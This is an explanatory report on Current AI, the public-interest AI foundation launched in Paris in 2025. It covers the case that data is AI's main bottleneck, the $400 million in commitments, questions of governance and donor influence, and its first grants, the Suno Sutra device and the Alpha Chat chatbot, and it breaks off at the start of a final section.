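# Current AI, the public-interest AI foundation launched in Paris, as a model for sharing the benefits of AI

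## What is Current AI, and what problem was it created to address?

Current AI is a nonprofit that funds and builds public-interest AI, which is AI built and governed to serve the public, including needs that private companies have little commercial reason to meet. A group of governments, foundations and technology companies launched it in Paris on 11 February 2025, during the AI Action Summit, with about $400 million in announced commitments. *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (Kahn, 2025) reports that its founder, Martin Tisné, was also France's special envoy to the summit for public-interest AI and chief executive of the AI Collaborative, part of the philanthropy of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. He therefore made the case for the foundation on France's behalf while running one of its main private backers.

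Current AI began as a grant-making foundation and later started building products too. Ayah Bdeir, who had led AI strategy at Mozilla, the nonprofit-owned maker of the Firefox browser, became chief executive in January 2026, according to Graham's *Open Source Is Mischief*. The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind is building AI's 'public option'* reports that by July 2026 she was describing the goal as a free public alternative to commercial AI, comparable to the World Wide Web. The founding argument is narrower than that and mostly about data.

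France and India co-chaired the summit. Two earlier meetings of governments, at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, had concentrated on catastrophic risks such as engineered pathogens. *LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman, Hugging Face CEO Clement Delangue sign open letter* (Kahn, 2025) describes the French government as eager to add AI's scientific and economic benefits to the agenda, along with nearer harms such as job losses and discrimination. In the closing declaration (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), the signatories announced a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator" to support shared digital goods and reduce fragmentation between existing projects. The name Current AI does not appear there, but the description fits, and *L'intelligence artificielle* (French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs, 2025) lists Current AI, "hosted in Paris and open to the whole world", among the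 summit's results.

### Public-interest AI and public goods

Ten governments at the summit endorsed *The Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2025), which supports a global initiative of this kind. The Charter leaves the definition of public interest open, stating that it "manifests differently for different communities, countries, and contexts", but says that it requires public participation and must serve equity. The German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung (2025) set a stricter test for the related term "public AI". The systems must be accountable to the public, anyone must be able to access the underlying computing power, data and models, and each project must have a clearly defined public purpose. A charity's translation service that ran on a company's closed model could satisfy the Charter but fail the Bertelsmann test.

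Current AI's backers use the term "public good" to mean something open to all that many people can use at once, such as a freely available dataset. Markets tend to supply too few public goods because whoever pays for one cannot easily charge the people who benefit. For example, collecting medical data on how a disease develops means following patients for years, scanning them, taking samples and cleaning up the records. A company that paid for this work and then released the data would be giving it to its competitors.

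Parkinson's disease research shows how such data can be produced anyway. The Michael J. Fox Foundation's *Data Resources* page describes a study, launched in 2010, that looks for biological signs of the disease's onset and progression and shares de-identified clinical, imaging and molecular data with researchers. The foundation also gave a grant to Verily, a health-data company owned by Google's parent Alphabet that already had the technical skill, to produce a large, publicly available set of molecular data on Parkinson's patients. Current AI had no part in either project, but Tisné wanted this kind of spending on a larger scale.

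Patient records also fit the definition poorly, since a file that anyone can download may expose the people in it. In an open letter backing the new foundation, a group of technology executives and investors asked for "high-value data sets" that the public could use in "privacy-preserving and safe ways". The French ministry likewise wrote of sharing health, education and science data in a controlled way. A dataset with restricted access is not strictly open to all, so much of what Current AI's founders called public goods would be open only under certain conditions.

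### The founding argument

Tisné told Kahn that data is the bottleneck for public goods, whereas people usually assume that a lack of computing power keeps universities, charities and smaller countries from building useful AI. AI developers gather much of their training text from the internet, but the material one would want for a cancer model, or for a tool that helps people analyse government policy, is mostly not there. The Charter's signatories also called high-quality, well-governed data "the main bottleneck".

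Whether a foundation of Current AI's size can make a difference depends on this claim. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) puts the computing cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra model at $191 million. At that price, the sum announced in Paris would have paid for about two training runs, but it would go much further if spent on datasets.

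Some evidence supports the claim. Most leading models work best in English, as Dennis and colleagues note, and developers who want to serve speakers of other languages often lack the text and recordings to do it. Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the open copyright licences, reported after the 2026 AI summit in Delhi that startups, researchers and governments repeatedly named the shortage of good local datasets as a basic constraint. This testimony from people who build such systems is good evidence that data is scarce, but weaker evidence that it is scarcer than chips.

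Other analysts dispute the ranking. The Bertelsmann white paper, as summarised by the foundation's reframe Tech project, identifies critical bottlenecks in computing power, data and models. Dennis and colleagues add that these resources depend on one another, so a large supply of one may be of little use without the rest. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) points to the expense, in addition to training, of running a finished model. This stage, called inference, needs continuous access to specialised processors and has attracted comparatively little research funding. Tisné's claim probably holds for a speech recogniser in a small language or a model that reads one type of scan, where the data does not exist until someone collects it. It is much harder to defend for a general-purpose assistant with millions of users.

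Tisné argued that governments often already hold the missing datasets, which the public cannot easily access, and that in other cases they could create datasets that the private sector cannot. States would then be suppliers as well as donors, and a country with little money would have something to contribute. The argument also assumes that the records are usable. The GovLab's *Why Responsible Data Access will determine the Future of AI*, drawing on work with data holders, cautions that much existing open data consists of tables, while AI developers often need unstructured material such as text, images and sound. Preparing an archive's contents may therefore cost more than opening it.

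Tisné also wanted the foundation to support small models, each built for a specific use. He argued that they take less energy to train and run, and that developers can more easily keep them from amplifying bias. The energy claim is fairly straightforward, since a smaller model does fewer calculations for each answer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the practical example of farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, from a model small enough to run on the handset. The claim about bias is only partly persuasive. A model with one job has fewer uses to test before release, but a small model that learns from a skewed set of patients will still reproduce the skew.

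Tisné said the market "could go either way", toward domination by a few firms with proprietary models or toward open models that could spread control of AI more widely. The Charter's signatories worried that openness so far depended on a few companies choosing to release parts of their models, a choice those companies could reverse. Tisné's remedy was to fund a "resilient open source AI ecosystem" that would not depend on their goodwill.

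Later evidence supports part of this. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best model with downloadable weights (the numbers a model learns in training) trailed the best closed model by three points on a leading capability index, at 60% of the price. Customers therefore have an alternative to the closed firms, though the top four models were all closed. The alternative is only partly open, since none of the sixteen notable releases Mozilla examined came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for. Fully open models, released with their training data and methods as well as their weights, are rarer. Mozilla's example is a national model that a public consortium in Switzerland trained on public supercomputers.

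Even a fully open model needs hardware to run on, and *If open source is to win, it must go public* argues that most people can reach open-weight models only through commercial services or expensive hardware. Open release can weaken the hold of the companies that make models while leaving the companies that own data centres as strong as before. The AI researcher Abeba Birhane made a related criticism in *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*, which credited the Paris summit with progress, including its attention to public-interest AI, but said it had overlooked how closely AI was tied to market concentration and corporate power.

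### The three launch programmes

*Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), the MacArthur Foundation's press release for the launch, announces the partners' three areas of work, which closely follow the argument.

The data programme was meant to widen access to valuable, locally relevant datasets in fields such as media, healthcare and education. That could mean paying to assemble new datasets or paying for the legal and technical work that lets outsiders use existing ones safely. OpenMined's *Reflections on the 2025 AI Action Summit* names the Open Trusted Data Initiative as an early flagship. OpenMined develops software that lets researchers analyse private data without seeing it.

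To promote openness, Current AI was to fund open standards and open-source tools that make AI systems more transparent and secure. These tools include safety software, which the French ministry listed among the things the foundation would finance, along with multilingual AI and the protection of children. One example of such software comes from ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a separate nonprofit that debuted at the same summit. Euronews (2025) reported that ROOST would develop free safety tools for public and private organisations to adopt.

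The accountability programme covered transparency, public engagement and auditing (examining a model or its training data for faults such as bias). The partners also wanted ways to measure AI's social and environmental impact. The programme fits the definition of public-interest AI well because companies have an obvious reason to underfund independent scrutiny of their own products. However, Tisné's argument about data does little to support the programme.

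In the same release, President Emmanuel Macron promised partners access to "data, infrastructures and computing power", but none of the three programmes was for computing power. The release included no budget for any programme and no target that outsiders could use to judge one.

### International AI benefit sharing

Supporters of Current AI hoped that its work would reach well beyond France. Researchers call that ambition international AI benefit sharing, which Dennis and colleagues define as efforts to support and speed up access to AI's economic and wider social benefits across countries. They distinguish three channels, which correspond roughly to the inputs, products and profits of the AI industry.

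One channel is to share the resources used to develop AI: computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. For example, the company Cohere's Aya project collected data in dozens of underrepresented languages and made it public for others to train on. This sharing lets local developers build what their country needs, if they have the other resources.

A country can also gain access to finished AI systems through subsidies, open models or lower prices. Dennis and colleagues discuss charging users in poorer countries less, as Netflix already does. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which over a year is at least a fifth of average income per person in the countries the World Bank classes as low-income. Cheaper access spares a country the cost of developing its own systems, but it is of little use to people who are offline. In sub-Saharan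 Africa, only 37% of the population used the internet in 2023.

The remaining channel is money. An AI company could set aside part of its profits for cash transfers to people in poorer countries, or a public body could collect and distribute the funds. Recipients could spend the money on whatever they needed most. Dennis and colleagues offer this mainly as a proposal, and note that large-scale redistribution tied to a single technology would be unusual.

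They also sort the reasons for sharing into three groups. Some advocates want inclusive growth. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and without deliberate effort the gains from AI may go mostly to rich countries and owners of capital. Others want technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs and without undue outside control. Still others have geopolitical aims. A leading AI state might offer access in return for following safety standards, or to win allies and customers.

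These motives can conflict. Suppose a government donates computing power on the condition that the recipient use only cloud services from the donor's own companies. The donor gains a market and the recipient may see some growth, but the recipient ends up more dependent than before. Dennis and colleagues also warn that a provider could withdraw the help after the recipient has planned around it.

All three motives appeared at the launch in Paris. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* reports that UN secretary-general António Guterres warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots" and welcomed Current AI as a contribution to building capacity in all countries. Tisné appealed to self-determination when he told Kahn that countries other than the United States and China had more in common than they thought. Macron said that Current AI would help develop "our own AI ecosystems in France and Europe"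 and foster innovation throughout the world.

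## Who pays for Current AI, and who decides how the money is used?

Current AI's main backers are the French government, four American philanthropies, Google and Salesforce. The launch release does not list their individual contributions, though The Next Web later reported France's share as €100 million. Tisné chairs the board. Current AI's launch documents do not explain how it chooses grants or whether the countries it hopes to help have a vote.

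### The money

Kahn called the $400 million an "initial endowment". Foundations normally invest an endowment and spend only the returns. At a 5% spending rate, $400 million would provide $20 million a year indefinitely, whereas spending the capital over five years would provide $80 million a year. Current AI did not use the word "endowment" at its launch. It announced "a $400 million investment" in the MacArthur Foundation's copy of *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), and called this investment "initial" in the version it sent out through PR Newswire.

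"Investment" is also misleading, because the backers expect no return. The evidence best supports "commitment", meaning money a backer has promised, whether or not the backer has paid it. Two days before the launch, Gulf News' *11 tech bosses back launch of 'public interest' AI partnership* reported that the money "would come from" governments, companies and philanthropies. In July 2026, The Next Web still referred to "total commitments".

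The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs gave the sum as 400 million euros, probably by mistake, since both versions of the release give dollars. Euronews' *Here's what has been announced at the AI Action Summit* (2025) converted the $400 million to €387 million. At that rate, the ministry's figure would be about $413 million. France's own €100 million would be about $103 million, so France promised roughly a quarter of the total whichever currency is correct.

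That is modest by the standards of French industrial policy. The Secrétariat général pour l'investissement's *France 2030* (2026) puts the state's support for nine French AI research clusters at nearly €360 million, out of a €54 billion national investment plan.

Current AI also set a target of $2.5 billion over five years, which meant raising another $2.1 billion by early 2030. In July 2025 Current AI (2025) described itself on social media as "backed by over $400 million". The announced total had hardly grown a year later, when The Next Web gave much the same figure and more than a quarter of the five years had passed.

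The wording of the target may also have changed. The release described the goal as raising $2.5 billion, but The Next Web wrote that the group aimed to "mobilise" that amount. In development finance, money mobilised often includes what other organisations spend alongside the one reporting the figure. If Current AI now means this, the target has become easier to meet.

Much less is known about what funders have actually paid. Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital told Computer Weekly at the launch that "people are putting their hands in their pockets", but neither version of the release records a payment. Current AI has clearly received some money, because it awarded its first $3.2 million in grants in 2026, less than 1% of the sum announced in Paris.

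French government announcements do not show how much France has paid. In May 2026 the Secrétariat général pour l'investissement, the office that runs the national investment plan, announced that the third phase of an AI scheme called Pionniers de l'IA would open in "strategic partnership" with Current AI. The office gave no amount and did not specify whether the state would pay Current AI, pay projects that Current AI helps to choose, or only coordinate with it.

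The launch figure does not separate money already paid from money promised for later, but other records could. US private foundations must list in their annual tax returns both the grants they paid that year and those they have approved for later payment. In France, an association that receives more than €153,000 a year in public subsidies must publish audited accounts. If Current AI is a French association and the state pays it by subsidy, France's contribution alone would bring it under that rule.

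### Who the partners are

Current AI's press release sorts its backers into four lists. The seven core partners are the French government, the AI Collaborative, the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Google and Salesforce. "Core partner" is the label closest to "major funder", but the release does not define it. The MacArthur Foundation's copy of the release lists Google, Salesforce and two of the foundations as "other funders", while the newswire version has "other funders and partners", which makes it less clear who is paying.

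The nine country partners are Chile, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. According to the release, governments had committed to "supporting the partnership", which need not involve money. The release also lists unnamed "other leading governments" among the sources of the $400 million, so at least some governments besides France were expected to contribute.

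Five organisations appear as supporters: the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, the grocery-delivery company Instacart, the Norrsken Foundation, and two AI developers, Pleias and Sakana AI. Kahn inferred from the label that they had committed less than the core partners, but the release does not show that they had committed any money.

The eleven champions are the executives and investors who signed the open letter, and they include a leader of each of the five supporting organisations. France is listed as both a core partner and a country partner. Because of these overlaps, the coalition is narrower than the 32 entries across the lists suggest.

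Sources count eight, nine or ten governments because officials published overlapping lists. Digital Policy Alert's *Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the public interest was adopted* lists ten signatories of the Charter, including India and Switzerland. Current AI's list of country partners omits India. A footnote to the summit's closing declaration, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), lists nine countries, including India but not Switzerland. Computer Weekly combined the two, reporting nine governments but naming ten.

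The MacArthur Foundation's copy of the release says "eight governments", which may leave out France, since Kahn counted France plus eight other countries. The figure may also refer to the eight countries that appear on every list. The newswire version says ten, which is the correct number of signatures on the Charter. Current AI itself has nine country partners.

### How Morocco joined

Morocco's case suggests that being a country partner did not yet make a country a full member. Morocco signed the Charter in February 2025 and appeared on both lists of nine, and the Élysée's footnote already called it a "founding member" of the public-interest AI platform. Yet in July 2025 iAfrica reported that Morocco had joined Current AI as a founding member by signing a memorandum of understanding at the country's first national AI summit. Current AI described the same event as deepening the partnership.

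Morocco endorsed the Charter in February and signed a memorandum of understanding in July. Such a memorandum usually records what two parties intend to do without binding them in law. According to iAfrica, this one came with an unstated amount of Moroccan government funding and plans for pilot projects in linguistic diversity, healthcare and algorithmic accountability. Morocco's membership would become formal only at a later "constitutional general assembly".

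Morocco was to help fund Current AI and be a place where it tried out its work. This role could give a middle-income country more influence than it would have as an aid recipient. But if membership depends on a contribution, poorer countries could be at a disadvantage. iAfrica's account does not establish whether Morocco had to pay to join.

### Leadership and legal form

Current AI had no permanent chief executive for most of its first year. It announced an interim committee on 13 May 2025. The World Policy Conference's *Arno Amabile* describes Amabile, an adviser to France's special envoy for AI, as a member of the "Founding Committee". In July, iAfrica called Tisné president of the "steering committee". All three names may refer to the same body. Current AI advertised for an initial chief executive on 16 July, and Ayah Bdeir took up the post in January 2026.

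Bdeir runs the organisation under a board that Tisné chairs, according to a biography from Groupe d'études géopolitiques, a Paris research group. Tisné still leads the AI Collaborative, one of the core partners. Founders often chair the nonprofits they start, and Tisné's position gives Current AI some continuity. But his two roles also mean he could take part in decisions about how Current AI spends his other employer's money, unless the rules prevent it.

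Sources differ on Current AI's legal form. The French ministry called it a foundation hosted in Paris, while the biography calls it an association. Under French law, a foundation consists of assets that donors have irrevocably dedicated to a purpose, and it has a board but no members. An association is a group of members, who normally approve the accounts and elect the board at a general assembly.

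The plan for Morocco fits an association better. "Constitutional general assembly" is probably a literal translation of *assemblée générale constitutive*, the meeting at which an association's founders adopt its statutes. If so, Current AI announced $400 million in pledges more than four months before its members met to adopt its rules. But the biography dates the association to February 2025, so Tisné may have set up a simpler legal body first.

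Membership would not guarantee Morocco an equal say with France, because an association's statutes can give some members more votes than others. The launch release does not mention voting rights for countries or communities, or identify who approves grants. The Next Web's report on the first grants names no selection committee either. It places the recipients in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. Of these countries, only Kenya was a country partner at the launch. Giving every country partner a vote would still have excluded the governments of Lebanon and Brazil, and the communities whose languages and records the projects use.

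The Next Web describes Current AI's approach as building with communities as well as for them. That may give people real influence over a particular project, but not necessarily a say in Current AI's budget. In the interview published by Graham, Bdeir described Current AI as a technology company, a philanthropy and a government organisation at once, and acknowledged that this "creates complexity". She also said its vision was "not governed by any one country or any one company". Outsiders would need to see the statutes and a full list of directors to check that claim.

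### Google and Salesforce as funders

Google and Salesforce sell commercial AI, and Current AI exists partly to offer the public an alternative. Critics can reasonably ask whether they would fund a serious competitor. The Next Web quotes Bdeir's answer: "They're not investors, they're funders." Funders own no shares, receive no dividends and cannot push for a profitable sale, so for a nonprofit this is a good answer to the worry that backers will want their money back.

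Current AI still has to raise most of its $2.5 billion target, so a large donor could influence its choices just by hinting that it might not give again. Staff might avoid a project that would embarrass the donor, even if nobody asked them to. Companies that donate can also benefit without a financial return. Google, for example, can train its models on an open dataset like anyone else, and it has far more computing power than most users to make use of it.

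Some evidence suggests that the money has not stopped Current AI from scrutinizing big technology companies. The Next Web quotes Bdeir as saying that these companies build multilingual models "to expand their market, regardless of consent or context", and the first grants included money for tools to audit AI systems. But general criticism of the industry does a donor little harm, so an audit that found a serious fault in a Google product would be a harder test of Current AI's independence.

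Knowing how much Google and Salesforce promised would also help in judging the risk. Only France's share has been reported, so the two companies could have promised anything from a few million dollars to more than France did. They are two of the seven core partners, which would limit their power if each partner had one vote, but the release does not mention partners having votes.

Other nonprofits publish more than Current AI does. The Partnership on AI, which brings AI companies together with civil-society groups, lists its directors publicly and explains in *Transparency and Governance* that its bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and nonprofits. When it started, its board had six directors from nonprofits and six from companies including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, with Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind sharing one seat. Companies still get half the board under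 this arrangement, but outsiders can see that and object to it.

Current AI would need conflict-of-interest rules that state whether donors can appoint directors, veto grants or restrict how their money is spent, and that require directors to withdraw from decisions affecting their employers. The rules should cover suppliers as well as donors. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a launch supporter, and Mozilla, Bdeir's former employer, both contributed to a chatbot that Current AI released in July 2026, and that Sakana AI, another supporter, has agreed to build technology with Current AI. These partnerships may be sensible, since few organisations have the necessary skills, but the rules should require Current AI to disclose who chose the partners and whether anyone with an interest took part in the decision.

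Governments need the same scrutiny. The Secrétariat général pour l'investissement presented its partnership with Current AI as part of a French effort to build a "third bloc" in AI. A country that wants to stay outside all blocs might hesitate to join on those terms. The strongest safeguard for audits would be a guarantee that no donor, public or private, can see the findings early or stop their publication.

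## What has Current AI funded and built so far?

Current AI awarded its first grants in June 2026, giving $3.2 million to four organisations. It has also produced prototypes of an offline language device called Suno Sutra and a chatbot called Alpha Chat, along with a public catalogue of open-source AI. In a podcast interview, Bdeir summed up the strategy as "fund, build, bridge". Current AI pays others to develop public-interest technology, builds some with partners, and connects the people doing this work.

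### The first grants

The recipients are Masakhane, which develops technology for African languages; the Institute for Worldmaking, a research lab concerned with Arab culture; Portal sem Porteiras, a Brazilian group working with Indigenous communities in the Amazon; and the African Internet Rights Alliance, a coalition of digital-rights organisations. The Next Web reports the total but not each recipient's share, which averages $0.8 million.

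Masakhane's project is to produce datasets for more than 50 African languages. The continent has over 2,000, according to Tech Economy's *Masakhane Hub Unveiling Funding to Bridge AI Gap for 50 African Languages* (2026). If Masakhane received the average grant and split all of it evenly among 50 languages, each would get $16,000 for speakers, transcribers and checking.

Masakhane's African Languages Hub was already inviting proposals for datasets in 50 languages in January 2026, five months before the grant, so Current AI may be enlarging an existing programme. The hub also has other backers, so Current AI cannot fairly be credited with everything the hub produces. The hub's *Announcement successful applicants* names the Gates Foundation, Microsoft's AI for Good Lab and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, as partners in a related initiative. It also reports more than 800 applications to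 the hub's third call for proposals, which suggests that researchers would take up extra funding.

The grant to the Institute for Worldmaking, for work on Arab cultural history, reflects a concern of Bdeir's. She told Hanna that she once asked an image generator for a picture of an iftar, the meal that ends each day's fast in Ramadan. It produced orange hummus, small, nearly empty plates, and no water. She blamed training images that show the Arab world as Western outsiders imagined it. Current AI later set up a grant programme called Culture Preservation. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Institute for Worldmaking* describes the institute's existing public database, a searchable record of how major institutions acquire, describe or leave out futurist works by Arab artists.

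Portal sem Porteiras is developing offline tools that keep Indigenous communities' data inside their territory. The African Internet Rights Alliance is working on tools for auditing AI systems. This is the only one of the four projects that clearly belongs to the accountability programme announced in Paris.

### Who controls the data

According to The Next Web, Bdeir admitted that no grantee had fully solved the question of who owns the data. She said missionaries' Bible translations in some Indigenous languages had become training data before the communities had consented.

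How open the data should be depends on the project. A Masakhane dataset is most useful if any developer can download it, but then a large company can use it without owing the speakers anything. The Amazon tools avoid that problem by keeping the data local, but then the data is not a public good in the founders' sense. Much of the data auditors need belongs to the companies they are examining, and good tools will not help much if those companies refuse access.

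Unite.AI, a technology news site, reported that the grants include consent checkpoints, at which a community can stop a project. The article is machine-written, so it is weak evidence unless Current AI or a grantee confirms it. With checkpoints of this kind, a team generally needs the community's agreement before starting each stage of a project, such as recording speech, labelling it, training a model or releasing the results.

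How much power this gives people depends on who gets to speak for the community and whether a grantee loses its funding if the community refuses, which would give the grantee a reason to press the community to agree. It also depends on timing. Nobody can recall the copies of an open dataset once it has been released, so a checkpoint can fully protect people only if it comes before release.

Current AI's leaders have discussed the problem without settling it. Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI* (2026) records a session in Delhi at which Tisné cited the Māori view, as he understood it, that information about Māori culture is part of that culture. He wanted to balance open software with tighter control of data. Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for the Paris summit, replied that a culture gains from being represented in AI, but its living artists may want payment or the right to refuse. She suggested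 letting individual artists opt out, but said she was not sure how to resolve the rest.

### Suno Sutra

Suno Sutra is a handheld computer with a microphone, camera and screen that answers spoken questions without an internet connection. Current AI built it with Bhashini, the Indian government's language-technology programme, and they demonstrated it at the Delhi session on 20 February 2026. Bdeir said the work had taken five or six weeks.

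The first application is for people with impaired vision. The user takes a photograph and asks about it in, for example, Hindi. A speech-recognition model transcribes the question, and a translation model translates it into English. A language model then uses the question and the photograph to write an answer, which the translation model translates into Hindi and a speech model reads aloud. All four models run on the device.

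Errors can build up along such a chain. If each of the five steps succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, the user would get a fully correct result only about 77% of the time. The developers also had to shrink the models through quantisation, which stores their numbers less precisely. Shailendra Pal Singh of Bhashini said on stage that this had not reduced accuracy, but he gave no test results. When the engineer asked in English, the device correctly named three brands of chocolate bar on a table. That is little evidence of how well it works in the 22 Indian languages it supports.

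Translating questions into English also fits poorly with Current AI's interest in preserving cultures. If a Hindi word has no good English equivalent, the translation may lose its meaning before the question reaches the language model. Collecting more Hindi recordings would improve the speech recognition but not the translation.

Digital India's *Making AI for Everyone* calls Suno Sutra a prototype. The ministry's later statement, carried in The Tribune's *Digital India BHASHINI Division, Current AI and Kalpa Impact launch VYOMA*, calls it a "reference device", meaning a design for others to adapt. Neither Indian government source presents it as a product in use. The Next Web's article begins with a farmer whose plant is dying, as an example of the kind of person the device could help.

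Bhashini's chief executive, Amitabh Nag, said in Delhi that its systems handled about 15 million inferences, or individual runs of a model, every day. Current AI's contribution was to help put Bhashini's language models on a device that works offline.

Further development depends partly on the VYOMA Innovation Challenge, a competition with a deadline of 5 July 2026. Twenty teams were to receive free developer kits, and Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Vyoma Frugal AI Innovation Challenge* lists prizes of up to 8 million rupees, about $83,000. Winners could also get a chance to deploy their work with government departments. The organisers invited developers worldwide at the Delhi session, but according to a summary of the rules on the funding-news site fundsforNGOs, only Indian companies and startups can enter, and unregistered teams must register if selected.

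Bdeir argues that Current AI should build hardware because dependence starts there. Startups that build on a company's device, as they did with the iPhone, cannot easily leave it. Rest of World's *Open-source AI hardware could weaken Big Tech’s grip on AI* reported that Current AI and Bhashini planned to publish the full designs, and by July The Next Web described the device as open source. The prototype still runs on Jetson, a computing platform from the chipmaker Nvidia. Andrew Tergis, the lead engineer, said the software would work on other platforms, which would let builders change suppliers, though they would still have to buy chips.

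### Alpha Chat

Alpha Chat is closer to the free public alternative that Bdeir has promised. Ten organisations assembled it in seven weeks, and Current AI launched it in Geneva in July 2026. The Next Web names Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab among the ten. It reports that the contributions included a model, safety tools and computing power, but does not specify who supplied each one.

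The underlying model is Apertus, the Swiss national model that Mozilla cited as an example of full openness. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. EPFL's *Apertus* describes the entire development process as openly accessible. An auditor can search the training data for private information or for text that a community never agreed to share. If only the weights were open, Current AI could run and modify the model but could not check what it had learned from.

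Current AI chose Apertus as the model for its chatbot, Alpha Chat, after an independent evaluation of open-weight models, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*. The criteria were data provenance, openness, governance and multilingual ability. They did not include general ability at tasks such as reasoning or coding, where Apertus started well behind. Swissinfo's *Switzerland launches transparent ChatGPT alternative* compared the first version, released in September 2025, to a model that Meta had released in 2024. The Swiss team has since produced a newer version, described in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*, but EPFL's account of Alpha Chat does not specify which version the chatbot uses. People who want the most capable assistant still have good reason to choose a commercial one.

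People could also chat with Apertus before Alpha Chat existed. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) invited readers to do so on the day the model was released. Alpha Chat therefore mostly contributes the layers around the model.

The interface does not present the chatbot as a person or encourage people to keep talking for as long as possible. It shows users how much time and energy they have used and lets them delete all their data with one click. Another view shows which tools the system uses during a conversation. Users could see, for instance, that an answer drew on a web search, but not why the model produced a particular wording.

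Users must also place some trust in the delete button, because they cannot see what remains on a server. EPFL says it neither operates Alpha Chat nor manages its users' data. Current AI and its project partners are responsible for that. Suno Sutra largely avoids the issue by processing everything on the device.

Alpha Chat is the first milestone in AI Potluck, a 12-month project to build an easy-to-use AI product entirely from open-source components. The project should run until about mid-2027. Bdeir called the quick build "proof that we can do ambitious things if we collaborate". The chatbot is good evidence that the components exist and fit together, but EPFL calls it experimental and gives no user numbers or test scores.

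The project also moves away from Tisné's argument in Paris for scarce datasets and small models for specific uses. A general chatbot competes where commercial companies are strongest, and Current AI or its partners must pay for computing power every time someone uses it.

### The Gap Map and the Sakana AI agreement

Current AI's catalogue, the Open Source AI Gap Map, is less ambitious and already usable. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Open Source AI Gap Map*, reports that the first version describes 421 products from 228 organisations: 266 software tools, 85 models, 50 datasets and 20 hardware projects. Another 24,400 items have yet to be researched. Willison found the underlying files more exciting than the map because Current AI had released them under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, which makes the catalogue a public good in the strict sense. The small number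 of datasets is consistent with Tisné's claim that data is scarce, although it may also reflect which products the compilers researched first.

The agreement with Sakana AI, a Japanese developer that supported Current AI at its launch, is at an earlier stage. The Next Web reports that the two organizations plan to build a shared, open AI stack (the layers from chips to applications) for the Japanese language and for communities in the Global South that large models serve poorly. The article mentions no budget or delivery date.

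### Is the spending too small and too slow?

The first grants amount to 0.8% of the $400 million in commitments. But the backers may have promised their money over several years. If they paid in equal parts over five years, the first round would be 4% of one year's income.

The 0.8% figure is a fair measure of how much Current AI has awarded in grants, but a poor estimate of its total spending, because it leaves out staff and the engineers, parts and computing power that products and pilot projects need. Partners supply some of these resources themselves, so even full accounts would not capture everything behind Alpha Chat. But grantees often receive their money in instalments, so the amount paid out from this round could stay below $3.2 million for some time.

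The sixteen-month delay between the launch and the first grants is harder to excuse. Current AI had no permanent chief executive for most of that time. Bdeir herself told Hanna that there was only "a short period" to change how a few companies control AI.

Asked whether $3.2 million can make a difference, she replied, "Scale is not always the measure. That is the Big Tech paradigm," according to The Next Web. But five months earlier in Delhi, she had argued that Current AI had to match the financial scale and ambition of the dominant companies to become a real alternative. Both statements can be right if they apply to different projects.

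Her reply suits the work in the Amazon, where a tool for a few villages will never have millions of users. It makes more sense to ask whether residents still use the tool a year after the grant ends, for purposes they chose, and whether they have been able to change or stop the project. For Masakhane, researchers could compare how many mistakes speech recognisers make in each language before and after training on the new data. The auditing tools could be judged by the faults they uncover and how many of them companies then fix.

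The same defence does not work for Alpha Chat. Bdeir wants a public alternative "available to anyone, for free", so it matters how many people use it, how much it costs to serve each of them, and how good its answers are in languages that commercial chatbots handle badly.

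## How well does Current AI work as a model for sharing AI's benefits between countries?

Current AI shows that governments, foundations and companies can start sharing AI resources without a treaty. It is a weaker model for guaranteeing poorer countries a share of AI's benefits, because it gives them no claim on AI companies' profits and no assured access to the most capable systems. Policy writers have so far cited it as an example of new funding, but rarely as a design to copy.

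### Who cites Current AI

*Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026), a white paper on how to pay for AI in low- and lower-middle-income countries, mentions Current AI twice. It lists Current AI among recent commitments, and later pairs it with a proposed $60 billion African fund as a sign of growing interest. It draws its lessons about fund design from nine other funds, including the vaccine alliance Gavi, the Green Climate Fund and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. Current AI was a year old at the time and had not yet made a grant, so it had no results to study.

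Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* lists Current AI as one of two major initiatives announced in Paris, where UN secretary-general António Guterres also welcomed it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses the French plans that came before it. Anne Bouverot had called for a €500 million international fund for public-interest AI, a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries, and a world AI organisation to set binding standards. Current AI resembles the proposed fund, but none of its launch programmes paid for computing infrastructure in developing countries, as the 1% scheme would have.

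Some writers on sharing AI's benefits do not mention Current AI. Two months after its launch, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, asked which redistribution mechanisms could be set up within 6 to 18 months, but did not mention Current AI. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) also omits it, although the report refers to new funding from coalitions of countries and philanthropic organisations. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies published a separate list of funding announcements, but an entry there would show only that officials knew about the funding.

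### What Current AI shares

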